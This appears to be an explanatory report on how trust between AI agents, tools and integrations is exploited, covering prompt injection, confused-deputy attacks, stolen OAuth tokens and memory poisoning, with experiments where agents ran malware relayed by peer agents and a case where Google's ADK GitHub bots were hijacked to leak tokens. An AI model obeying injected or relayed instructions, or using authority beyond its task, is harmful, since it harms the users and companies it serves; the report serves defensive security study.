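# How trust between AI agents and connected services is exploited, detected and contained

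## Agents, integrations and what it means for one to trust another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. Companies now run several agents side by side and connect them to services that other companies operate. In these systems, trust means that one agent acts on another's message, or a database answers any request with a valid access token, often without checking again that the request is legitimate. An attacker who controls one component can use that trust to reach others, and the intrusion may look like ordinary business traffic because each step uses a connection that somebody set up on purpose.

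### Agents and the protocols that connect them

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to a person, an AI agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, calls a tool, reads what the tool returns and picks the next step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can take in information from its surroundings, keep track of a task over several turns, plan and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal, and change something outside itself through tools or messages to other agents.

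Everything the agent reads, including web pages, tool outputs and stored notes, goes into the same context window, the text the model uses to work out its next step. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that this gives attackers many more ways in. The best-known is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its operator.

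In a multi-agent system, two or more agents pass tasks, results or approvals to each other. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. Some systems create new sub-agents while they run. Agents may also share a memory that they can read and write, so a note from one agent can influence another weeks later.

Two open standards cover most of the connections. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), links agents to tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes MCP as a consistent way for agents to find and use outside tools, data and services. The protocol's documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2025) divides the work among a host, which is the application that runs the model;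 servers, which offer the tools; and clients inside the host, one for each server. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The version it released that month dropped the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and client identity.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for connecting agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, which lists its abilities in a fixed format and gives an address for contacting it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). Any agent that reads the card can then pass it work without a person arranging the handover. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. The first stable version, from March 2026,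 added signed cards, which let a reader verify cryptographically whose card it is, but a signature is not evidence that the agent behind the card will behave well.

### Tokens, grants and service accounts

An integration is a standing connection that lets one service read data or act in another. Before such connections had a standard, users commonly gave an outside application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. To cut off one application, the user had to change the password, which cut off all the others too.

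OAuth replaced the shared password with an access token, a digital credential that grants its holder stated permissions, usually without a password or a second login step. The common procedure runs as follows:

1. The application sends the user to an authorisation server, which the service that holds the data trusts.
2. The user logs in there, with a second factor if the server demands one, and approves the access.
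3. The application exchanges proof of that approval for an access token.
4. The application presents the token with each request, and the service that holds the data checks the token and answers.

The OAuth grant is the consent that the user or administrator gives in step 2. (In the standard, "authorization grant" means the credential that represents this consent.) The token's scope defines what the consent covers, such as reading records but not changing them.

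Access tokens are meant to expire soon. To keep the application connected, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor to the 2012 standard, lets the server decide how long a refresh token lasts. One policy it mentions extends the token's life as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, a regularly used integration can keep its access long after everyone has forgotten approving it.

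The same draft describes two properties of tokens that matter for almost every attack on integrations. First, the ordinary kind of token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. The draft recommends tokens bound to one sender instead, which require proof of a further secret. Second, the authorisation server evaluates its access policies only when it creates a token. After that, the service that holds the data need only confirm that the token is valid and covers the request. This saves a lot of work in a large system, but it also means that nobody checks whether the access still makes sense when the token is used.

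Some software acts without a user behind it. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes a service account as an account typically used by an application rather than a person. An application that logs in as a service account can access everything the account can, and so can any user or service with permission to impersonate the account. Service accounts, people and agents are all principals, meaning that a system assigns each an identity and permissions. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people, which is hard when an agent uses the account of the employee who set it up.

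### An invented example: the shop

This section and later ones use an invented online shop as an example. A public-facing support agent reads customers' messages, a review agent approves refunds, and a payment agent pays them. Another company runs the shop's chat service and holds an access token for the shop's customer database, so that staff can see a customer's details beside a conversation.

| Component | Reads | May do | Acts on without a fresh check |
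|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customers' messages, order records | Answer customers, send refund requests | The output of its order-lookup tool |
| Review agent | Refund requests, the shop's refund rules | Approve or refuse refunds | The support agent's summary of the case |
| Payment agent | Approvals | Pay money to customers | Any approval under the review agent's name |
| Outside chat service | Conversations, customer records | Query the customer database | Its own company's staff accounts and software |
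| Customer database | Queries | Return customer records | Any valid token |

A refund request passes from the customer to the support agent, then the review agent, then the payment agent. This sequence of principals is a delegation chain, and at its end a component that never received the customer's message authorises the payment. The chat service is outside the chain, but its blast radius (everything an attacker could reach or change from it) includes the customer records. The shop's payment agent is hard to reconcile with the Australian guidance, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

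### What a trust relationship is

For security engineers, trust has to be something they can find in a system, whereas in everyday use it is an attitude. In one definition of *trust relationship* in NIST's security glossary, one party may trust another completely, accepting any statement as a basis for action, or only within a specific range. A second definition concerns a pair of cryptographic keys that, once in place, give one system continuing access to another. NIST separately defines trust as a willingness to act on other parties' assertions in the expectation of a good outcome.

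Component A trusts component B for a given action when A takes that action because of a message, credential or piece of code from B, without checking it again at that moment. Trust runs in one direction and covers particular actions. The payment agent trusts the review agent about refunds, but the review agent need not trust it about anything. If the payment agent pays on every approval it receives, it trusts the review agent, even if the shop's engineers never decided that it should. Relying on an earlier check is still trust. The customer database relies on a check made when the authorisation server issued the chat service's token, and circumstances may have changed since then. Trust can also be transitive, meaning that it passes along a chain and exposes A to everything B trusts.

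The thing that a component trusts can be any of four objects, and a system may handle one well and another badly.

One agent may trust the content of another's message, as when the review agent takes the support agent's summary as a true account of what the customer wrote. It may also trust the sender's identity. The payment agent pays because an approval bears the review agent's name, and if nothing verifies that name, anyone able to send the payment agent a message can approve a refund. Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation determines whether to allow it. Neither establishes whether the content is true. If a hostile customer has misled the support agent, the review agent receives a misleading summary from a genuine sender.

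A stored credential is the third object. The customer database responds to the chat service because the service presents a token, which shows that somebody once consented to the connection but not who holds the token today.

The fourth object is installed code, including tools. An agent picks a tool largely by its description, and the Australian guidance warns that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive. These labels are hints, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog stressed in March, and a client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The difficulty is then deciding which servers to trust. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's.

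### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker takes over a person's account by obtaining a password or a logged-in session and posing as that person. Defenders know this pattern well. The login may come from an unusual place, a second login step may block it, and the owner may notice messages they never sent. Agents and integrations fail in three ways, each departing from this pattern at a different point.

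**Credential theft** means that the attacker steals a token or key and uses it directly. It is the closest of the three to an account takeover, but the thief does not have to pass the user's login or second factor, because the user already did so when approving the integration. The token also has no owner who reads its outgoing messages. A thief with the chat service's token could copy the shop's customer records without interacting with any of the shop's agents. According to the Australian guidance, theft is easier where organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Activity under a shared key also does not show which agent was responsible.

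In an **instruction hijack**, the attacker misleads an agent through what it reads, without stealing anything or logging in. The agent's code and credentials are unchanged, and its identity is genuine. It is like a fraudster talking a clerk into making a payment, rather than taking over the clerk's account. In the shop, a customer could hide instructions in a complaint so that the support agent requests a refund for an order that never existed. The agents further down the chain would then be confused deputies, components tricked into using their legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Changing passwords would not help, since the same complaint could mislead the support agent again.

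**Component tampering** means that the attacker alters the code, tools or memory an agent depends on. The nearest parallel for a person is malicious software on a work computer, where the right employee logs in but the machine does something else. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the invented shop. An organisation adds another company's scheduling component to an agent that sorts support requests, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only once, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

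Attackers can also target an agent's memory, and a person's account has nothing quite like it. Chu reports that one published attack, MINJA, used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in agents' memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That rate covers only the planting of entries, not the harm they later caused. Chu also describes how a document from a routine web search could corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

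A single attack can involve more than one kind of compromise. If an agent obeys instructions on a hostile web page, that is an instruction hijack. If it also saves the hostile text to its memory, the attacker has tampered with a component, and closing the conversation no longer removes the problem. A malicious MCP server is a compromised component from the start, and it can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a tool's description. A hijacked agent may also hand over the access tokens it holds, which adds credential theft to the attack.

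### How the OWASP list names these risks

Security teams often refer to a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes free security guidance. The list, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 after work with more than 100 experts, sets out ten risks for agentic applications. Three bear directly on trust between components, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives short definitions of them:

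- Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) covers attacks that exploit delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles to gain unauthorised access. Use of the chat service's stolen token would belong here.
- Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) covers forged, intercepted or altered messages between agents, where authentication or integrity checks are weak. A fake approval sent to the payment agent is an example.
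- Cascading failures (ASI08) occur when a single fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows. The fault may be an honest error, so this category reaches beyond attacks.

Among the other entries, agent goal hijack (ASI01) corresponds to instruction hijack, while supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) and memory and context poisoning (ASI06) are mostly forms of component tampering.

The list classifies risks and does not measure how common they are. In the post that launched it, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call the risks the lived experience of early adopters but give no counts. They name an example for six of the ten categories, but for none of the three that most directly concern trust between components. Research papers do not show how common the risks are either. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and the timescale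 of the attack. Only 6.3% of the placements fell on slow or dormant threats to multi-agent coordination, the surrounding ecosystem and governance. One person did the sorting, and the result measures how much researchers have written about such attacks, not how often they happen.

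## Why an agent follows a request from another agent

A language model that refuses a harmful request from a user may carry out the same request when another agent passes it on. In the invented shop, the review agent might turn down a customer who demands a refund for an order that never existed, but approve the same refund when the support agent submits it as a routine case. Part of the reason is that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and an agent's role is just more text in that stream. Training also teaches models to cooperate with the system around them.

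### How a peer's message reaches the model

The support agent's message is in the same context window as the review agent's standing instructions (its system prompt) and the refund rules. Markers in the text separate the operator's words from the user's, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight. Training doesn't enforce this priority, so the review agent can still follow a sentence in a refund summary as if it were an order. Messages from other agents often have no category of their own and appear where user messages or tool outputs normally go.

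If a sender claims to be the head of refunds, the model cannot tell from the message text alone whether that is true, so something outside the model has to check. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a trust management component that decides whether an agent should accept an incoming message into its context. The paper reports that most existing frameworks let agents act on messages without any verification.

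A claim about rank can change whether an agent follows a request. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes conversations between two agents of unequal status in which one made an unsafe request. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. Some of the requests were mild (one asked for a dirty joke), so the result is better evidence of deference than of danger. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents were about equally likely to act on a request the user had not allowed, whoever sent it. Agents did not reliably hold back in either paper when a request lacked proper authority.

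Agents also help people other than their owners. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), such people asked agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests that did not look harmful, including some that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. Agents may therefore follow requests from other agents as part of a general tendency to help whoever asks.

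### The experiment with 18 models

The most direct evidence on peer requests comes from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and tried to make an agent install and run a malicious program on a virtual machine. The harmful command took one of three routes:

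- **Direct injection:** the user's own message contained the command.
- **Poisoned retrieval:** the researchers hid the command in a document in the agent's knowledge base, and an innocent user's question led the agent to read it.
- **Peer request:** an agent read a poisoned document but had no tool for running commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that did.

An attack succeeded if the program ran and connected to the attacker's machine. The researchers tested six prompts for each route, with up to three runs per prompt, and counted a model as vulnerable if at least one run succeeded. The last column of the table shows how many pairs of model and prompt led to a success, counted from the paper's detailed results.

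| Route | Vulnerable models | Successful model–prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Poisoned retrieval | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Peer request | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Earlier versions gave different ones, so numbers quoted elsewhere may not match.

Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted poisoned retrieval, and Llama 4 also resisted direct injection. All three ran the program when a peer agent asked them to. In the poisoned-retrieval and peer tests, the system could answer the user correctly while it ran the program, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

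The 100% is partly a result of the counting rule. When each pair of model and prompt is counted separately, requests from a peer agent succeeded only slightly more often than direct injection, and the advantage came from models that had resisted the user. Claude Opus 4 ran the program for two of the six direct prompts and five of the six peer prompts. Llama 4 went from none to four. DeepSeek's model ran it for all six direct prompts but only four of the peer prompts.

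Lupinacci and colleagues changed the message along with the sender, so trust between agents may not be the only cause of the difference, although they argue that their design isolates it. The direct prompts used urgent, manipulative language, and one used odd spelling to evade filters. The calling agent forwarded only the bare command. The second agent's system prompt also stated that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. A model might refuse a direct prompt because it looks like an attack, but carry out the forwarded command because it looks like the job its instructions describe. A cleaner test would send the same bare command from a user and from another agent, under the same system prompt.

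In a smaller follow-up with three of the models, what an agent could do with its tools mattered at least as much as who was asking. The researchers first replaced full command access with a tool that only checks whether another computer is reachable. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked on all three models, but the peer route failed every time because the second agent took the network address it needed and ignored the rest. The peer route worked again on all three when the researchers supplied a different tool with an option that can start other programs.

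The experiment covers one harmful outcome and one small application for each route. Its agents ran with an ordinary user's rights on an unmodified machine, and the models' commands ran without an independent check. The researchers chose this setup to find out whether models are safe enough on their own. The 100% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the attack would succeed against a company that checks commands before running them. The models also date from late 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them.

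### Trail of Bits' demonstrations

The security company Trail of Bits built a set of small systems in 2025 to show how such attacks spread through a team of agents. The basic system, described in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, has an orchestrator, an agent that reads web pages and an agent that runs code. When the user asks for a summary of a web page, hostile text on the page leads the web agent to pass code to the code agent, which runs it. The code agent sees only the web agent's request, not the page.

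Other demonstrations get the same result in different ways. A tool with a reassuring name includes instructions in its output, or the web agent saves hostile text as a user preference and acts on it during a later task. In one case, the agents send private medical records out of the system. Another system uses a model to screen web content for safety, but the attack gets past this check because the hostile text is in the web address instead of the page. The check relied on the assumption that hostile text could come only from the web, but in a multi-agent system it can also come from a user or another agent.

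The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates. The demonstrations build on an attack that Triedman and colleagues discovered. According to the company, that attack succeeded even when individual agents had strong defences against prompt injection or explicitly recognised the prompt as unsafe.

### Results from 2026

*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (July 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the 18-model one but has less uniform results. It compares harmful requests sent directly to an agent with the same requests sent through a pipeline, in which a planner agent passes work to an executor agent. It covers 30 scenarios with three trials each. "Laundered" requests present the harmful task as ordinary operational work. The table shows how often the agent performed the harmful action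 or gave detailed instructions for it.

| How the request arrived | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, direct | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Planner's wording, direct | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Original wording, through the pipeline | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Laundered, direct | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Laundered, through the pipeline | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

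Relaying a request lowered compliance for GPT and Claude but raised it for Gemini and DeepSeek, so language models don't share a fixed tendency to obey peers. Wording had a more consistent effect. Laundering the request's wording raised compliance in all four families when the request was sent directly. For Gemini, the planner's wording alone, sent directly, accounts for about two-thirds of the increase seen with relaying. This supports the suspicion that some of the peer effect in the 2025 experiment came from cleaner wording.

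The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. The language model GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and its compliance rates were 13 to 28 percentage points higher than those from alternative judges, with the largest gap on GPT's answers. DeepSeek's rise of about eight points could easily be due to the judge's errors. Claude's rate was only 1.1%, so over-counting can't have inflated it by much.

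In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents in 14 ways, including through messages between agents and manipulation of the orchestrator. Without defences, 31.2% of all injections succeeded, as did 43% of those that arrived in tool outputs. Paul and Nandy do not name the models in the workshop slides, so it is unclear whether the figures reflect the latest ones.

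### The trust-vulnerability paradox

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trust-vulnerability paradox", in which more trust between agents makes them better at their tasks but also leads them to disclose more than they should. The paper argues that making agents more suspicious of each other would therefore make them worse at their tasks.

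The researchers tested this with pairs of agents, in which the first held sensitive information and the second asked for help. For example, a manager agent might know the payroll, while a project agent needs only the total cost of a team. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low (0.1), default (0.5) or high (0.9). They collected 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, four models and three frameworks for running agents.

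The main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations whose final output contains more than the task needs. A second measure, authorisation drift, is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. For Llama-3-8B in the AgentScope framework, the over-exposure rate was 0.05 at low trust, 0.22 at default trust and 0.71 at high trust. Its drift was 0.078, the highest of the four models. GPT had the lowest drift, at 0.024, and its over-exposure rate rose from 0.05 to 0.41.

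The effect of trust also depended on the framework. With DeepSeek as the model, the exposure rate rose from 0.12 to 0.50 in AgentScope as trust increased, but only from 0.38 to 0.56 in AutoGen, where exposure was already high at low trust. In one AutoGen scenario, exposure instead halved as trust rose.

The study gives good evidence that telling a model to trust someone makes it disclose more. The trust values of 0.1 and 0.9 are less precise than they look, because the prompts in the appendix set trust with a sentence, such as one telling the agent that it trusts its colleague very much. An agent that then reveals a password is partly following its operator's instructions. The agents also had no tools, memory or network access, so the experiment measures disclosure in conversation, not harmful actions.

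The other half of the paradox has much weaker support. A trade-off between usefulness and safety is plausible, but this experiment does not measure one. The paper defines no metric for task success, and the success figures it reports for Llama-3-8B are the same as the model's over-exposure rates. The graph it cites for those figures plots exposure. In some scenarios, success and over-exposure would be hard to separate anyway. In one, a warehouse is on fire and the manager needs an employee's help to save the gold, but nobody can enter without the password. Sharing the password saves the gold, but it also counts as over-exposure under the study's strictest standard, which permits no sensitive information in the output.

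Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. Splitting a secret among several agents cut Llama-3-8B's exposure at high trust from 0.71 to 0.38, and adding a guardian agent that checks replies cut it to 0.36. Both defences slightly raised that model's exposure at low trust.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, accepts the paradox and tries to avoid it by separating an agent's reputation from its permissions. Each agent is scored on five layers: information reliability, behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and institutional governance. A controller grants a permission only while the combined score and the scores for the layers relevant to that permission stay above set thresholds. An agent that behaves pleasantly still loses its riskier permissions if its information becomes unreliable.

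Failures count for more than successes. If an agent passes a share ρ of the checks in a layer, and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its trust score settles at

T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13. In a numerical simulation, the scores came within 0.007 of the formula, and a compromised agent lost its permissions within a few interactions. The simulation assumes that every layer has a check that gives useful, if noisy, information. Building such checks is the hard part in a real system, because someone has to create a test that detects when the support agent's summaries are no longer true.

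### A defect of models or of system design

One explanation for why agents obey their peers is a gap in safety training, which Lupinacci and colleagues suggest has mainly covered exchanges between people and AI and neglected those between AI systems. Some of the models they tested recognised a malicious command when a user sent it but ran it when a peer did, so these models may know how to spot such commands but fail to apply that knowledge to peers. Developers could address this by training models on hostile messages from other agents.

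The best evidence for this view is how much compliance varies between models. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Claude complied with 1.1% of the relayed requests in their original wording and Gemini with 37.8%. A better model would also help every system that adopts it, without each company having to redesign its own system.

Even a low attack success rate may not be enough to protect an agent, though. Claude's 1.1% is one success in 90 trials. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Trail of Bits also doubts that progress in models will solve the problem. It reports that safety training works less well for agents and that more capable models can be easier to attack.

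The case for a design defect rests on the fact that many dangerous requests look harmless. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a university course in which the instructor's agent is allowed to announce a new deadline but a student's agent is not. A model cannot tell whether such an announcement is legitimate or fraudulent without knowing who is allowed to make it. In the paper's experiments, models refused direct requests to lie, but a malicious user could present false information to an agent as fact and the agent would unknowingly pass it on. The paper concludes that better models alone are probably not enough.

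Changing the system around a model can have large effects, even when the model stays the same. Three models obeyed a peer agent's attack when they had full command access, but not when their tool could only check a network address. Paul and Nandy cut the overall success rate of injection attacks from 31.2% to 4.2% by signing messages, cleaning inputs and outputs, limiting each agent's tools to its role and watching for unusual messages. No single measure was enough, because attackers who adapted to one defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

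The right explanation depends on the request. A command to install malware is harmful whoever sends it, and a well-trained model can refuse it. But training cannot teach a review agent whether a particular order existed, so when a refund is requested, either the review agent has to check the order record or the payment agent has to refuse any approval that does not match one. For actions like payments, the design explanation is therefore stronger, and better training is a useful second layer. However, extra checks slow a system down, and an agent trained to doubt every other agent may finish less of its work.

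## The confused deputy: using a trusted agent's authority

A "confused deputy" is a component tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term dates from 1988 and first described an ordinary program on a shared computer. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found the same fault in agents that Google used to manage a software project and in agents that ServiceNow sells to businesses.

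### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the engineer Norm Hardy explained the problem through a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. In the story, customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it would put debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used and saved these statistics in its own directory. To let it do so, Tymshare's engineers had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

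The same directory contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

Nobody had stolen a password. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in the directory. The operating system correctly determined that the compiler could write to the file, but it didn't check who had chosen that file.

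Hardy considers several obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse any file name in another directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there, and the directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when written and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

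According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the access of the customer who ran it. It should have used the licence for the statistics and the customer's access for the debugging output, but it could not specify which one applied to a request. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and not all of these concerned files.

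Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. Instead of typing a name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not use the compiler's permission to write there. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on this principle and so had an interest in promoting it, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on the product. One mechanism determined which file the compiler wrote to, another determined whether it had permission, and nothing tied that permission to the person making the request.

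### Why agents are easier to confuse

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between Hardy's case and an agent's. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas an agent's decisions depend on the text it reads and can vary between runs. Authority in an agent system is also spread across people, operators, sub-agents and services. Finally, the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's output rather than as an explicit command to the system.

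The paper illustrates this with a user who authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the payment.

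A program like Hardy's compiler can be repaired, because code can keep a file name separate from an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that the same is possible for language models. The article calls them "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in division between data and instructions, and it therefore recommends limiting the damage. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads emails from strangers, for example, would then have no access to powerful tools.

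Suppose the invented shop has no such limit. A customer complains about a £40 lamp and hides text in the complaint that leads the support agent to request a £900 refund. The customer may ask for a refund but has no access to the payment agent. The support agent has permission to send refund requests, so the review agent receives a properly formed request from a genuine sender and approves it. The payment agent then pays because the approval bears the right name. Each agent has used only its own permissions, yet the customer has received money that the shop never owed.

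Some wrongful refunds are ordinary fraud. If the shop refunds cheap items on the customer's word and a customer lies about a broken lamp, the agents have applied the shop's rule as its owners intended. The customer has not taken control of any agent's authority.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents a working example, similar to the invented shop, in which a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund. In one of the proposed defences, the agent signs every change it makes to the database. The signature would reveal if somebody altered a refund afterwards, but it would not stop this attack, because a misled agent would put a valid signature on the $10,000 refund. The design therefore also includes a rule outside the model that blocks refunds above the order's value.

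### How it differs from credential theft and privilege escalation

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack with a set R, which contains every pair of a principal and a resource that the principal may access. The attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The employee cannot access the personnel database, but the agent can, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent answers, it has used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

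In this definition, the user is the person who logged in and started the task. In many attacks on agents, that person is innocent and entitled to the data, while the instructions come from whoever wrote an email or a support ticket. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes these attacks by using a broader definition, in which an agent with legitimate authority is a confused deputy if injected content manipulates it into using that authority for the attacker's goal.

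The table compares this with two other ways to gain access.

| | What the attacker gains | Who appears to have acted | What ends the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | A token or key that works without the agent | The token's owner | Revoking the token |
| Ordinary privilege escalation | New permissions for an account the attacker controls | The attacker's account | Removing the permissions and repairing the flaw that gave them |
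| Confused deputy | An action by a component that already had permission | The deputy | Checking whether the party behind the request may have the action |

Revoking the support agent's token would stop the false refunds only until the shop gave the agent a new one.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Delegation Without Trust* has a separate category for injected content that makes an agent acquire or use permissions beyond what its task requires. The invoice example would also fit there, since the task never required a payment. A deputy can also give the attacker a token or a new role, after which the attacker no longer needs the deputy.

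Guidance for companies also mixes the categories. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that manages purchasing and has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy, but it begins with component tampering. They also give a purer example, in which an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

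One agent can exploit another as a confused deputy only if the system lets agents delegate tasks and the receiving agent treats the request as authorized, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to the new agent.

### Google's Agent Development Kit

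The Agent Development Kit (ADK) is Google's software for building agents. Google develops its Python version in a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change to the code. Google's team used agents to handle some of these issues and pull requests. The agents ran in workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub starts when a particular event happens.

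In June 2026, Pillar Security reported to Google that an outsider could use one of these agents to start another with more power. Lisichkin (2026) published the details in August in *I'll Just Call You*.

**The first path** began with a triage agent that read pull requests, labelled them and posted comments. It posted as adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, which GitHub gives to people a project's owners trust. Other workflows ran more powerful agents, based on Google's Gemini models, that could review code or follow written instructions. These workflows started only when a collaborator or another trusted person addressed a comment to them.

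The workflow checked only who had posted the comment, so one posted by an outsider would have had no effect. But an outsider could put text in a pull request that led the triage agent to post the comment as adk-bot. The workflow didn't check on whose behalf adk-bot was posting, so it started and took the attacker's words as its instructions.

Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the repository's set-up, with a researcher's account in place of adk-bot. The model did not follow the planted text until it looked like a routine step under the project's contributor rules. In the real repository, another researcher had already made the triage agent post a harmless marker. This shows that outsiders could influence the real agent, but the evidence for the rest of the path comes from the replica.

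The second agent's token could not change the code, but the agent's settings did not restrict which commands it could run. An attacker could therefore extract the token and use it to tamper with the review process. They could edit other people's comments, dismiss requests for review and approve changes in the name of GitHub's automation account.

Lisichkin describes how an attacker might exploit this. The attacker submits a pull request that contains malicious code and waits for a member of the team to sort it. A second pull request then hijacks the agents and makes them rewrite the record of the first, so that the team member appears to have asked for an automated review that found no problems. A maintainer, someone who can accept changes, might then merge the malicious code into the project.

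**The second path** appeared when Google's team added two workflows over a weekend, shortly after Lisichkin had discovered the first path. Both workflows used Antigravity, Google's coding agent. One analysed new issues and posted its findings, again as adk-bot. The other wrote a repair and proposed it as a pull request, but only after an owner, member or collaborator had requested it in a comment. An outsider could open an issue that led the analysis agent to post this request, which started the repair agent. The repair agent then read the outsider's text as well.

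The repair agent was the more dangerous one to hijack. Google had limited its commands to two programs, but the agent could write files without any check, and one of the two programs can start others. An attacker could therefore run any code on the machine. Three credentials were available there: a key for Google's programming interfaces, a key for a Google Cloud service account, and adk-bot's personal access token, which is a long-lived key to the bot's account. Pillar's video shows the whole attack, which starts with a public issue that makes the agent a confused deputy and ends with the theft of the bot's token.

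### What the exposed token could do

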